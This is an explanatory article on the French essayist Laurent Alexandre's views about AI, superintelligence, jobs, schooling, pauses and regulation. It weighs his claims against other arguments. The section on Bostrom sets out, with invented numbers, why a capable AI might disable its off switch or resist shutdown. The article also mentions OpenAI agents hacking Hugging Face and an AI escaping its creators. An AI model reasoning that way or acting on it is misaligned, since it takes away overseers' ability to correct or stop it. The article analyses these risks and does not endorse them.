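# Laurent Alexandre on AI risk, superintelligence and whether AI can be controlled

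## Who is Laurent Alexandre, and what is the "war of intelligences"?

Laurent Alexandre (born 1960) is a French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist, best known in France for his books and talks on artificial intelligence (AI). His central idea is the "war of intelligences", a competition between AI, which is cheap and grows fast, and human intelligence, which is scarce and grows slowly. He thinks humans are losing, and he warns that machines more intelligent than any person could eventually endanger humanity. He still opposes slowing the technology down, and wants people to raise their own intelligence to keep up.

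### From surgery to AI

Alexandre trained in urological surgery and neurobiology, then took degrees at Sciences Po, the business school HEC and ENA, the college that for decades trained France's senior civil servants. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d'un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he practised surgery only briefly and never took up an administrative career. In 2000 he founded Doctissimo, a health website for the general public, and sold it eight years later to the Lagardère group for €139 million, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014). Aspen France's short biography, *Laurent Alexandre*, describes him as a co-founder of the site. In 2010 he bought DNAVision, a Belgian DNA sequencing company.

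In his 2011 book *La Mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death"), he predicted that combined advances in nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science would transform medicine and push back death. This brought him close to transhumanism, the view that technology should extend human life and abilities beyond their natural limits, though how close is unclear. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien placed him near the movement in 2014, but in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort* he distanced himself from transhumanist ideas and criticised the "barbarians" of the new technologies, while still expecting them to take over medicine.

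AI brought Alexandre a mass audience. On 19 January 2017 he spoke at an information day on AI in the French Senate. The recording, a single fixed shot of twenty minutes, reached a million views on Facebook in a week, according to L'Obs' *10 choses à savoir sur Laurent Alexandre, gourou de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). By then he was one of the most sought-after speakers in France, a group that could charge €5,000 to €12,000 per appearance.

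*La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences"), published later in 2017, is about how schools and brains must change once machines can do intellectual work. After the release of ChatGPT, Alexandre rewrote it as *La Guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* (2023; paperback 2024). He then wrote *Ne faites plus d'études !* ("Stop Studying!"), an attack on universities, with the essayist Olivier Babeau. In Nicolas de Pape's interview *Laurent Alexandre*, he said that he and Babeau were in a panic because degree courses no longer match where the technology is going. They recommend teaching oneself, taking very short courses and learning to direct AI systems. *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the Last-Chance Presidential Election", 2026), also co-written, extends the complaint to the state. Alexandre expects superintelligence to arrive during the term of the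 president France elects in 2027, and he wants senior officials who do not understand AI to be dismissed.

The National Assembly heard Alexandre in early April 2026. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances* (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), the report of a parliamentary mission on AI in culture and education, lists him and Babeau at a round table with Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former education minister. In a clip that circulated on X, Alexandre told the deputies to stop denying how powerful AI had become, and singled out Luc Julia, Renault's chief scientist and another of the mission's witnesses, as too reassuring. Roger Chudeau, who chaired the mission, later wrote that none of its witnesses, even the most enthusiastic, had claimed that AI could replace teachers. If that includes Alexandre, he objects to degrees and curricula more than to teaching itself.

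### What he means by strong AI

Alexandre distinguishes between weak and strong AI. Weak AI performs intellectual tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, without consciousness or a will of its own. Strong AI is conscious of itself and "endowed with free will", in the 2017 wording that Picard (2018) quotes in the book review *La Guerre des Intelligences*. Alexandre's darkest warning is that a strong AI might choose to enslave or destroy humans.

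Researchers who study the dangers of AI mostly use other terms. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, whether or not it is conscious. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what humans intend.

The two vocabularies differ in substance, because most safety researchers do not think an AI has to be conscious to be dangerous. A chess program beats its opponent without wanting anything in the human sense. Similarly, a system that plans well towards a badly chosen goal could work against the people trying to switch it off, simply because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In Alexandre's terms such a system would still be weak AI, so a reader who used his 2017 definition as the test for danger would look for self-awareness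 and could miss the threat. He has since moved some way towards the researchers' vocabulary. In a November 2026 interview he spoke of superintelligence, and of an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, without mentioning self-awareness.

### Cheap machines and expensive brains

The war of intelligences begins with costs and does not require strong AI. In his Senate talk, Alexandre separated AI from robots: robots take time and money to build, so they will replace workers only gradually, whereas AI, in L'Obs' summary, costs nothing and threatens hundreds of thousands of jobs. In his 2023 book, he wrote that AI is becoming "virtually free of charge" (as translated in Agence Europe's review, *La guerre des intelligences*), while biological intelligence is rare, limited and very expensive, takes a long time to produce, and goes on strike. He concludes that this difference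 leads automatically to a "cognitive crisis".

"Automatically" is too strong. Scarcity normally makes a thing more valuable, and a cheap substitute brings its price down. Suppose an accountant charges €200 for a report and a program writes an equally good one for €2. Clients will stop paying €200. But if they still need the accountant to check the program's report and answer for it, cheaper reports will mean more reports to check, and the accountant may earn more than before. So the argument depends on whether the machine's work replaces human work or complements it.

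In 2017 Alexandre advised educating children to be as complementary to AI as possible, which he called the only way for humans to make themselves indispensable. His book of that year proposes replacing IQ with a "quotient of complementarity with artificial intelligence". But people can complement AI only while they are better than machines at something that matters, and he forecasts that there will be fewer such things every year. He partly concedes the problem. Picard reports his fear that the minimum IQ a person needs to stay competitive will climb steeply from the 2030s. His advice offers nothing to people who fall below that minimum, which is one reason he turns to brain implants and embryo selection.

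It is also hard to know which jobs he considers safe. In a 2017 account of his views, L'Obs said chatbots would probably replace call centres, salespeople, notaries and journalists. By 2023 he was calling journalists a vital link in society, because somebody would have to certify what is real.

Alexandre extends his argument from work to school. He calls intelligence "the mother of all inequalities" and cites a 14-year gap in life expectancy between people with very high and very low IQs. He reasons that if intelligence matters this much, and machines are about to raise the level people need, the state's first duty is to make people more intelligent, ahead of justice and defence. He doubts that schools can do this. In the 2017 book he describes school as an obsolete technology, arguing that DNA determines at least half of our intelligence and that "everything happens before birth".

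The second claim does not follow from the first. A heritability of 50 per cent means that half of the variation between people in a given population is associated with genetic differences, and the other half with everything else. Alexandre's own examples, as Picard lists them, suggest that environment has a considerable effect on IQ after birth, if his figures are right. He says that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by 8 points, and that installing latrines raises a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because it reduces the infections that harm children's brains. He also says that the average French IQ fell by 4 points between 1990 and 2009, which is far too short a time for genes to explain the drop.

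The 2023 book is milder on schools and asks them to experiment with individualised teaching and protect pupils from screen addiction. *Ne faites plus d'études !* returns to the hard line, this time against universities. The parliamentary report contains a serious objection to this position. Chudeau and Calvez cite the education ministry's inspectorate, which warns that pupils who hand tasks to AI before learning to do them may never acquire the skill. The inspectors argue that nobody learns to judge written work well without having learned to write. That counts against very short courses in directing AI, because directing it takes the judgement that long study builds. The mission proposes compulsory AI training for all students within the existing system.

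Finally, Alexandre expects cheap intelligence to concentrate power rather than spread it. AI is nearly free to use, but it is expensive to build and needs data that only the largest platforms hold, which the public supplies with every search and uploaded photograph. He wrote in 2023 that control of ChatGPT gives OpenAI and Microsoft "a huge amount of power". Among states, he sees two contenders, the United States and China, and he describes Europe as the main course at a dinner where others divide up the century. As evidence, he says China's share of world research spending rose from 2 per cent in 1995 to 23 per cent.

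This part of the argument has held up better than the part about schools. Agence Europe's reviewer, Olivier Jehin, agrees with Alexandre that Europe lags badly. But he finds that Alexandre presents personal convictions as neutral science and often relies on "insufficient or inadequate data", with climate change and the history of violence as the main examples.

### The forecasts and how they have fared

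Alexandre attaches dates to his claims more often than most essayists, so some of them can be checked. In early 2017 he said that within ten years a computer's opinion would be more reliable than a radiologist's. The forecast concerns reliability, not jobs, and in principle it is easy to test by giving the same scans to a program and a group of radiologists and comparing both with the diagnoses that later tests confirm. The deadline falls in early 2027. He did not say whether the program has to win on one kind of scan or on everything a radiologist reads. His latest statement is narrower, that AI already treats patients better than doctors do "in certain fields", and by that account the forecast has partly come true.

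The 2017 book makes other predictions for 2030. It says orthodontists will disappear, because software will design cheap transparent aligners from a scan that an assistant can take. It also says doctors will have roughly the role that nurses have today, while the designers of medical software hold the real authority. Professional registers will show whether orthodontists have disappeared. Picard, a professor of neuroradiology, thought such predictions "probably exaggerated" but worth thinking about.

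Alexandre went much further at a dinner debate of the think tank Cercle Humania on 28 January 2025, saying that within a decade human intelligence would amount to a thousandth of that of advanced AI. The source is a podcast summary, *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, not a transcript, so the exact wording may not be his. According to the same summary, AI is gaining one IQ point every 4.5 days.

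Neither number can be checked, and the second does not support the first. One point every 4.5 days is about 81 points a year, or some 810 in a decade, which is steady rather than exponential growth. IQ scores rank people against each other around an average of 100, and only about one person in eight billion would score above 195. A machine that started at 100 and gained 81 points a year would reach 195 in about 14 months, after which further points have no agreed meaning. A person with an IQ of 150 is also not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100, so "a thousandth" has no unit either.

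The figures he borrows from others do not help. In the 2023 book he cites the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who expected AI a million times more powerful than ChatGPT within ten years, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expected the amount of intelligence on Earth to double every eighteen months, which is a hundredfold increase over ten years. Alexandre uses both as evidence for the same curve, although they describe different quantities and differ by a factor of ten thousand. His general expectation of very fast progress has been borne out.

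His most recent forecast is for 2027. In the headline quotation of the published summary of his November 2026 interview, AI overtakes the intelligence of all humans that year ("la totalité des humains"). In the answer printed below it, he says that AI should overtake almost all of them ("la quasi-totalité"). The difference matters because "almost all" allows for a few experts who still beat AI in their own fields, while "all" rules them out and could even mean the combined intelligence of the whole species, which would be a far stronger claim. The cautious version is in the running text of his answer and is the fairer one to hold him to.

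Alexandre's evidence includes mathematics, where he says researchers who thought AI would never solve problems at the highest level now find that it outdoes them. He is right about that, since during 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In programming, his other favourite example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. If his forecast for 2027 means that AI will outperform nearly everyone in fields like these, it was close to true before the year began. He may instead mean every kind of intellectual work, but he has not said what test would show that AI had reached that level.

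## How does he think superintelligence could endanger humanity?

Alexandre's argument for existential risk is that machines will become more intelligent than people, that a more intelligent species can drive out a weaker one, and that a machine with a will of its own might decide to enslave or destroy us. AI already outperforms nearly everyone in parts of mathematics and programming, so his claims about displacement and will are now more open to doubt than his claim about intelligence.

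To explain why the machines' lead would grow, he wrote in a 2023 essay for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that it takes thirty years to produce an engineer or a radiologist and a few hours to educate an AI. Training the largest models actually takes months, but his point still holds because a company can copy a trained model thousands of times, while every new radiologist must be trained from scratch.

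### The Neanderthal comparison

Alexandre uses an example from *Sapiens*, by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, to show what a cleverer rival can do. According to Picard's summary of the passage in Alexandre's 2017 book, our ancestors eliminated the Neanderthals even though the Neanderthals were also culturally advanced.

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and researchers still disagree about how much competition with Sapiens, climate, and small, scattered populations each contributed. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, and nobody has shown that they were less intelligent. They also interbred with Sapiens. Harari himself treats extermination as one of several possibilities.

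Even if Alexandre has the prehistory right, machines differ from a rival species. Sapiens and Neanderthals hunted the same animals, and natural selection had given both a strong drive to survive and reproduce. An AI system has no such evolutionary history, and it runs in data centres that people have to power and repair. A machine that wiped out its technicians before robots could replace them would soon stop working. Alexandre himself told his interviewer, Miailhe, in *La géopolitique de l'IA et de la robotique* in 2017 that versatile robots would not be common before 2030 at the earliest.

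These differences weaken the comparison, but it still partly holds. AI depends on people only until robots can do the repairs. Data centres already use electricity, water and land that people want for other things. Companies also select among AI systems, keeping those that get results and dropping the rest, which could favour systems that are persistent and hard to stop.

The comparison is most convincing where it involves no malice. Sapiens could have wiped out their rivals without deciding to, by occupying the best hunting grounds for long enough. Humans have driven many other species to extinction in the same way, by clearing their habitat for farms. Alexandre's darkest conclusion, however, is about a machine that decides to exterminate humanity.

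### A machine with a will of its own

According to Agence Europe's summary of the 2023 book, a slide into dictatorship would lead from technology companies, autocrats and single parties to a self-aware strong AI, which would choose between enslaving humans and destroying them.

Enslavement is the harder outcome to defend. Keeping slaves makes sense only if their work is worth more than their upkeep. Yet Alexandre expects human intelligence to be a thousandth of AI's within a decade, according to *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. A machine that far ahead would have little use for human thought, or for manual labor if it had good robots. It might need people for a while to run power stations, but it could pay or deceive them rather than enslave them.

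Destruction is easier to imagine, but self-awareness does not explain it, since people are self-aware and very few of them want to exterminate anybody. Alexandre also has a doubt that weakens his own premise. Picard quotes him asking how far a human being can be reduced to a program, whether of DNA or of a computer. If the answer is "not very far", a program may never acquire a will. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette calls fears of evil AI an "anthropomorphic distraction" from autonomous entities that humans have already made and that pose the same risks, a description that fits large companies fairly well.

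The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an argument that avoids this objection. He assumes only that the machine has a goal and plans well, not that it is conscious or hostile. The French edition of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence* (Dunod), includes chapters on what a superintelligence would want and whether catastrophe is the default outcome.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It will make none if somebody switches it off, fewer if somebody changes its goal, and more if it has more steel, money and computing power. Staying on, protecting its goal and gathering resources would therefore help it make paperclips, just as they would help a machine whose goal was curing malaria. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals, meaning goals pursued for the sake of something else. He argues that almost any final goal gives a capable machine reason to pursue them,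 and people could die simply because they were in its way.

An example with invented numbers shows why a machine might resist shutdown. If it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal when left running, but a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Disabling the switch for certain would raise that to 90 per cent. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, trying would improve its chances only if the attempt were more than 80 per cent likely to work, since at exactly 80 per cent its overall chance would still be 72 per cent. A weak machine would therefore comply while a stronger one with the same goal would resist, so good behaviour from today's systems is a poor guide to how more capable ones will behave.

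Bostrom's argument applies only to a machine that pursues its goal relentlessly over a long period and gives no weight to obeying its operators. Engineers may be able to build systems that don't resist being switched off, or that work only on short, bounded tasks. Whether they can do so reliably is an open research problem in engineering, and they can work on it without first settling what consciousness is.

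Alexandre comes close to this way of thinking in one remark. He told Miailhe that AIs were unlikely to stay aligned with us forever and steeped in Judeo-Christian morality. This claim about values drifting apart does not require AIs to be self-aware. But he gave no mechanism for the drift, and he went on to speak of "hostile and malicious" AIs. His machine kills because it is an enemy, not out of indifference like Bostrom's. Bostrom's argument about resources and shutdown does not appear in Alexandre's remarks to Miailhe, the 2023 essay or the November 2026 interview.

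### Losing power by giving it away

Alexandre has a better argument that doesn't depend on AI rebelling. In 2017 he attacked the reassuring idea that machines could take over technical work while people kept the jobs that call for empathy. Under this division, AI would analyse the genes of a child with leukaemia and nurses would comfort the child.

This is the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which he illustrated in 1817 with English cloth and Portuguese wine. Even if Portugal makes both goods more cheaply, the two countries produce more in total when each concentrates on what it does relatively best. Alexandre accepts that the same division of labour between people and machines makes economic sense, but he told Miailhe that it would be suicidal for the species, like a defence industry specialising in firecrackers in the age of the atomic bomb.

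Alexandre is right that Ricardo's result concerns output, not power. Trade can enrich both sides while making one entirely dependent on the other. If people stopped understanding power grids, banks and weapons because machines ran them better, they could no longer check the machines' decisions or take back control, even if no machine intended this. He makes the point as part of a stranger forecast of plots and secessions inside a "neuro-technological complex" that joins human brains to AI over the internet, but the argument about dependence doesn't rely on that forecast.

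He raised the same worry in the November 2026 interview, when asked whether AI would manage the coming upheaval better than people. He replied that, rationally, AI could govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He called AI an intelligent species that could become far superior to humanity, and described our coexistence with it as a fundamental question. Calling AI a species repeats the Neanderthal comparison and its problems, but the danger he described here is that people hand over decisions to AI because it makes them well.

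In the Brazilian edition of the 2023 book, *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (Alexandre, 2024), one chapter title means roughly "Humanity's life is in danger". Two sections of that chapter are titled "GPT-4 and the poisons" and "Will ChatGPT seduce us?". An earlier section title calls ChatGPT a weak AI, "revolutionary, but unconscious". He therefore discusses mortal danger in connection with systems he does not regard as conscious, which is unexpected given the warning about a self-aware strong AI. These titles show which subjects he covers, but not what he concludes about them.

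Such a chapter could plausibly cover poisons. A model that explains how to make one gives expertise to someone who already intends harm. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) includes both help with biological weapons and the paperclip machine among its five scenarios. Alexandre himself has described another kind of deliberate misuse, telling Miailhe that a "semi-strong" AI, a term he left undefined, would let its owner paralyse an adversary's economy and army.

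His other writing gives some idea of his worry about seduction. In the 2023 essay he warned that false documents, realistic videos and immersive virtual worlds could distort political debate. Agence Europe quotes him comparing generative AI to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. Such deception threatens judgement and democracy, but it would lead to extinction only if somebody acted on it, for example if an official gave a trusted system access to weapons.

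The essay ends with a forecast of an "existential crisis", which he defines as AI challenging what we are as individuals and as human beings. Such a crisis could be severe without killing anyone, so "existential" here does not necessarily imply extinction.

### Whose warnings he repeats

Alexandre cites Elon Musk more often than anyone else who is alarmed about AI. In 2017 he presented Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, as pessimists about AI. In the 2023 essay he quoted Musk's lament, made two days after GPT-4's release, about what would be left for humans to do, and used it to argue for brain implants. According to Agence Europe, he also cited Musk in that year's book on the danger that businesses could manipulate AI. Alexandre draws mostly on Musk's fear that the human brain is becoming obsolete, and to a lesser extent on his concern about corporate power.

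Alexandre takes another idea from Harari besides the Neanderthals. In *Homo Deus*, Harari imagines a society split into "gods", who control AI, and "useless" people, who no longer understand the economy. Alexandre agrees that this is a danger but not that it is inevitable. He admits in the essay that proving Harari wrong will be difficult, and he proposes raising everybody's intelligence.

Alexandre's 2023 essay makes Bill Gates look like a plain enthusiast by quoting only his remark that superintelligent AIs are our future. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Gates also recommended Bostrom's book and, in a talk in China, objected to people who say that AI is not a problem. Alexandre is fairer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom he quotes calling the move to superintelligence both the most promising and the most frightening project in history.

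The essay and the interviews of 2017 and November 2026 mention none of the people who have done most to develop or spread the argument for extinction risk. They leave out Bostrom; the physicist Stephen Hawking, who echoed Bostrom's warning; Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. The titles in the 2023 book do not name them either, though that is weak evidence about the text itself. Bostrom may have influenced Alexandre indirectly through Musk, who, according to The New Yorker, promoted Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

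### How likely, and how soon

In 2017 Alexandre said that the hundred best specialists would give widely different opinions, and that no earlier technology had divided experts so much. As examples, he put Musk and Ma on one side and Apple's Tim Cook, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and IBM's management on the other. All of them are business leaders, so his examples do not support a claim about specialists. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, are a better example, because LeCun rejects the fears of the other two.

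In the same interview, he came closest to dating a catastrophe when he mentioned hostile AIs emerging in "20 years, 200 years or 2,000 years". He was treating the danger as real and its timing as unknown, which is unusually cautious for him, since he has predicted a date for the end of orthodontists. He gave no probability in either that interview or the one of November 2026.

A numerical estimate of the risk entered the French debate in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that senior people in AI laboratories were more frightened in private than in public. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI exterminates humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Developpez.com's *« Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité »* (2026).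 Two days later Alexandre was one of five contributors to Atlantico's *10% de chances d'être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), a discussion of whether such fears are justified. Taking part does not commit him to the figure. Hubinger's estimate expresses an informed person's degree of belief, since there is no record of past cases behind it from which to measure a frequency.

### The sceptics' case

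LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for years, has long argued that systems trained mainly on text lack a grasp of the physical world and cannot plan as people or even animals do. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Alexandre mentioned LeCun in 2017, but only as an example of the talent France exports to the United States.

Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, is just as dismissive. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. As Jordan understands it, Hinton's argument is that researchers have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and would get explosive growth by pooling what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible.

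The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against part of this criticism, because critics had thought such systems incapable of serious reasoning. AI produced them without faithfully copying the brain, so Jordan's objection to the first step of Hinton's argument matters less than it did. But in mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, which lets a system learn from vast numbers of attempts. There is no such check for running a ministry or winning a war, so success with theorems does not settle how soon machines will master those tasks. It also does not address LeCun's point about wanting to dominate.

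Other critics question the motives of those who spread the fear. The trade-union magazine NVO, in *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), argues that talk of extinction lets technology giants steer public debate and influence their own regulation. Atlantico's *L'alerte Coxon décodée, manipulation médiatique et enjeux géopolitiques de l'IA* (2026) presents the alarm over Coxon's resignation as orchestrated. Jordan told Cerf that the companies' calls for regulation are for show, and that saving humanity will give them a convenient excuse when they miss their targets as listed companies.

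The suspicion is reasonable, and it also applies to Alexandre. He earns money from books and talks about the coming upheaval, and he supports his forecasts with quotations from the heads of NVIDIA and OpenAI. But having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. The theorems also offer a way around the problem, because anyone can run a computer-checked proof without trusting the company that produced it.

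Warnings about loss of control are harder to check from outside. *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre* (Puel, 2026) presents the view of OpenAI's chief scientist that AI is about to escape its creators. The chief scientist is well informed, but he is also an interested party. The French parliament's science office held the hearing where Alexandre spoke in January 2017. In a summary published by the Sénat that year, the office complained that no serious argument supported a 2015 open letter on the dangers of AI. That may be fair to the letter, but Bostrom had already published his arguments at book length in 2014.

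In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is the year's most relevant event, and both sides claim it supports their view. Jordan told Cerf that OpenAI had been running "rather stupid experiments", letting the agents do whatever they wanted and encouraging them, and he mocked those who saw self-aware machines plotting to destroy humans. If he is right about the encouragement, the incident is poor evidence that agents seek resources or access on their own, but it is still evidence that a leading laboratory can lose control of what its agents do to others. That is a reason to worry whether or not the agents were conscious, and Alexandre's case would be stronger if he dropped consciousness as a requirement.

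## Does he think AI can be aligned, regulated or paused?

Alexandre thinks nobody can pause AI. He expects its regulation to become a major subject of international law, but he attacks Europe's rules. He doubts that AI systems will stay aligned with humans forever, and in November 2026 he proposed two limits on what people should let them do.

### Why he expects a pause to fail

Alexandre told Miailhe in 2017 that AI research can't be stopped because companies and states are competing with each other. Musk had recently called for strong American regulation, and several Silicon Valley executives had replied that it would let China become the leading world power. Alexandre made the same argument more starkly on 19 June 2023, at a Paris conference hosted by a foundation close to the far-right Rassemblement National. He said that if France banned AI, its children would have Mandarin as their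 first language and French as an optional regional one. He also called AI "inevitable", according to the conference proceedings, *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (Patriots for Europe Foundation, 2025).

The best-known proposal of that year was much milder than a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila (2023), the Quebec AI institute, announced that its founder, Yoshua Bengio, had signed along with several hundred others. Musk and Harari also signed. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, though they did not explain how, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

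Alexandre does not seem to have commented on the letter by name. In his June 2023 talk he brought up a different text, the 22-word statement in which Altman, Gates and others ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He complained that growing "hysteria" was making reasoned debate difficult.

The closest thing to a reaction is an interview he gave the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, apparently in early 2024. The interviewer asked about Musk's latest call to slow down and mentioned the suspicion that Musk only wanted time to catch up. Alexandre said AI was moving too fast, especially for politicians, but he did not think anyone could slow it down. He said many of the people calling for a moratorium had fallen behind and wanted to delay progress until they were competitive. He also found it illogical that Musk feared all-powerful AI and responded by building a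 more intelligent one.

He has a good case against Musk, who launched his own AI company in April 2023, within weeks of the letter. That June, Musk said he hadn't thought anyone would actually agree to the pause, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (2023). Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) raised a similar suspicion of hidden interests and added that six months was perhaps both too long and too short.

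The accusation does not fit Bengio, an academic who was not selling a chatbot. If it were right, Google should also have supported a pause, because it was trailing OpenAI at the time and had as much to gain from a delay as Musk did. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one, according to Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*. Alexandre was still right about the outcome, since no leading laboratory stopped.

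### The race to the abyss

*Elon Musk signs open letter calling for a pause on AI training* (Capelouto, 2023) quotes the letter's description of laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The signatories called for a pause because of this race. Alexandre agrees that it is happening but thinks it is the reason nobody will stop.

In his 2023 book, Alexandre calls this the "Nash equilibrium of the race to the abyss", a section title in a chapter on whether the world will unite in the face of AI. According to another section title, technological moratoria will not hold, but that section is in a chapter about making children as intelligent as ChatGPT, so it probably refers to bans on enhancing people.

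A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, where no player can do better by changing only their own. It can still be bad for everyone. For example, two countries might each have to decide whether to halt AI development or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and are not Alexandre's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
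| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing. A's leaders therefore do better by racing whatever B does, and so do B's leaders whatever A does. Both countries end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both halted.

Penalties can change this result if somebody can detect cheating. Suppose a treaty punishes a country that races while the other keeps to the halt. Cheating gains that country 1 point, so it is no longer worthwhile once the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds 1. The penalty must be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

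The payoffs also change if winning the race may be fatal. Suppose that whenever either country races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, which is less than the 3 each country gets from a mutual halt, so neither gains by breaking a halt that the other is keeping. But if the other country is already racing, joining in is worth −0.1 and staying out is worth −1, because the catastrophe would also hit a country that stayed out. Both halting and both racing are now equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If a second racer also doubled the risk to 20 per cent, joining in would be worth −1.2, and staying out would be better even if the other country raced.

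This is awkward for Alexandre, because he believes in the danger. Somebody who thinks a superintelligence might exterminate its makers should not count winning the race as the best outcome. His pessimism makes sense only if the people in charge do not share his fear or ignore it. He told Miailhe something close to this when he said rivalry would push states to use AI to take the lead "whatever the risks". But then changing their minds could change the result, and few people in France have a larger audience for trying. Opinion does change, and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that the resignation post in which Jacob Coxon warned about the laboratories drew more than 110 million views.

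### Is a halt feasible?

Campaigners for a pause reply that verification is easier than it sounds. Pause IA's *La faisabilité d'une pause* proposes tracking specialised chips much as inspectors track nuclear material. Very few companies could supply a secret programme, because ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the best chips require, TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA designs the most powerful ones. Tracking would raise the chance of catching a cheat, the number that matters in the example above. But it would work better for new chips than for the millions already in data centres, and the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling.

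Pause IA also points to treaties that worked. The Montreal Protocol has helped cut emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99 per cent since 1986. Some 60 countries have banned human cloning wholly or partly, without a binding world treaty, and nobody has confirmed a case. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and cloning people gives a state no military advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of the group's examples, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI, because they also give a state power over its rivals. Treaties and inspections have slowed their spread without making the leading powers give them up.

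The group concedes that if one country regulates alone, AI development elsewhere becomes a national security problem, but argues that a pause in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough for now because China is far behind. That is less convincing now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. The group's warning that pessimism can be self-fulfilling is stronger. If racing and holding back are both equilibria, a country that expects the other to race will race too, and a well-known speaker who tells audiences that nobody can slow AI down makes that expectation a little more common.

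American politics has moved further than Alexandre's argument suggests. In 2017 he remarked that the Trump administration seemed unconcerned and was betting everything on growth and jobs. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that any company can drop if it fears losing ground, so the accord does little to slow the race. Two weeks later, Stubbs (2026) judged in *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l'IA ?* that regulation was still not on the agenda, because Americans thought slower innovation would hand first place to China.

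A law would bind companies that do not volunteer, and bills to regulate AI are pending in Congress. But an American law would not stop Chinese laboratories, and on Alexandre's timetable superintelligence may arrive before one takes effect. His prediction stands for now, although rivalry with China has not kept American politicians from trying to regulate AI.

### What he wants regulated

He told Miailhe that regulating AI would become a fundamental issue in international law, although rivalry made it extremely complex. He sharply criticised Europe for having 28 sets of laws and 28 data protection authorities, and for always putting consumers ahead of building an industry. Since machines learn from data, he argued, companies that cannot collect and sell it on a large scale will never produce powerful AI. He wanted a single European data market and leaders who understood technology, unlike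 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, who had boasted of not owning a smartphone.

By 2024 he was criticizing the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. He told the Revue that it would "castrate" European innovators and was an immense gift to Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Insult aside, Alexandre has a sensible argument that regulation can put European companies at a disadvantage to American ones. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a rule costs every company €5 million. That would be nearly 5 per cent of the €105 million that Mistral, the French start-up, had just raised in June 2023, but less than a hundredth of one per cent of Amazon's annual research budget, which Alexandre puts at over $70 billion. Thomas Fauré, a software entrepreneur who spoke at the same 2023 conference, made the point more carefully. He thought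 the aims of Europe's data protection law were probably good, but said that Europeans had bound their own companies with rules that foreign ones often ignored. One objection to Alexandre's argument is that the AI Act also applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models, most of whom are American.

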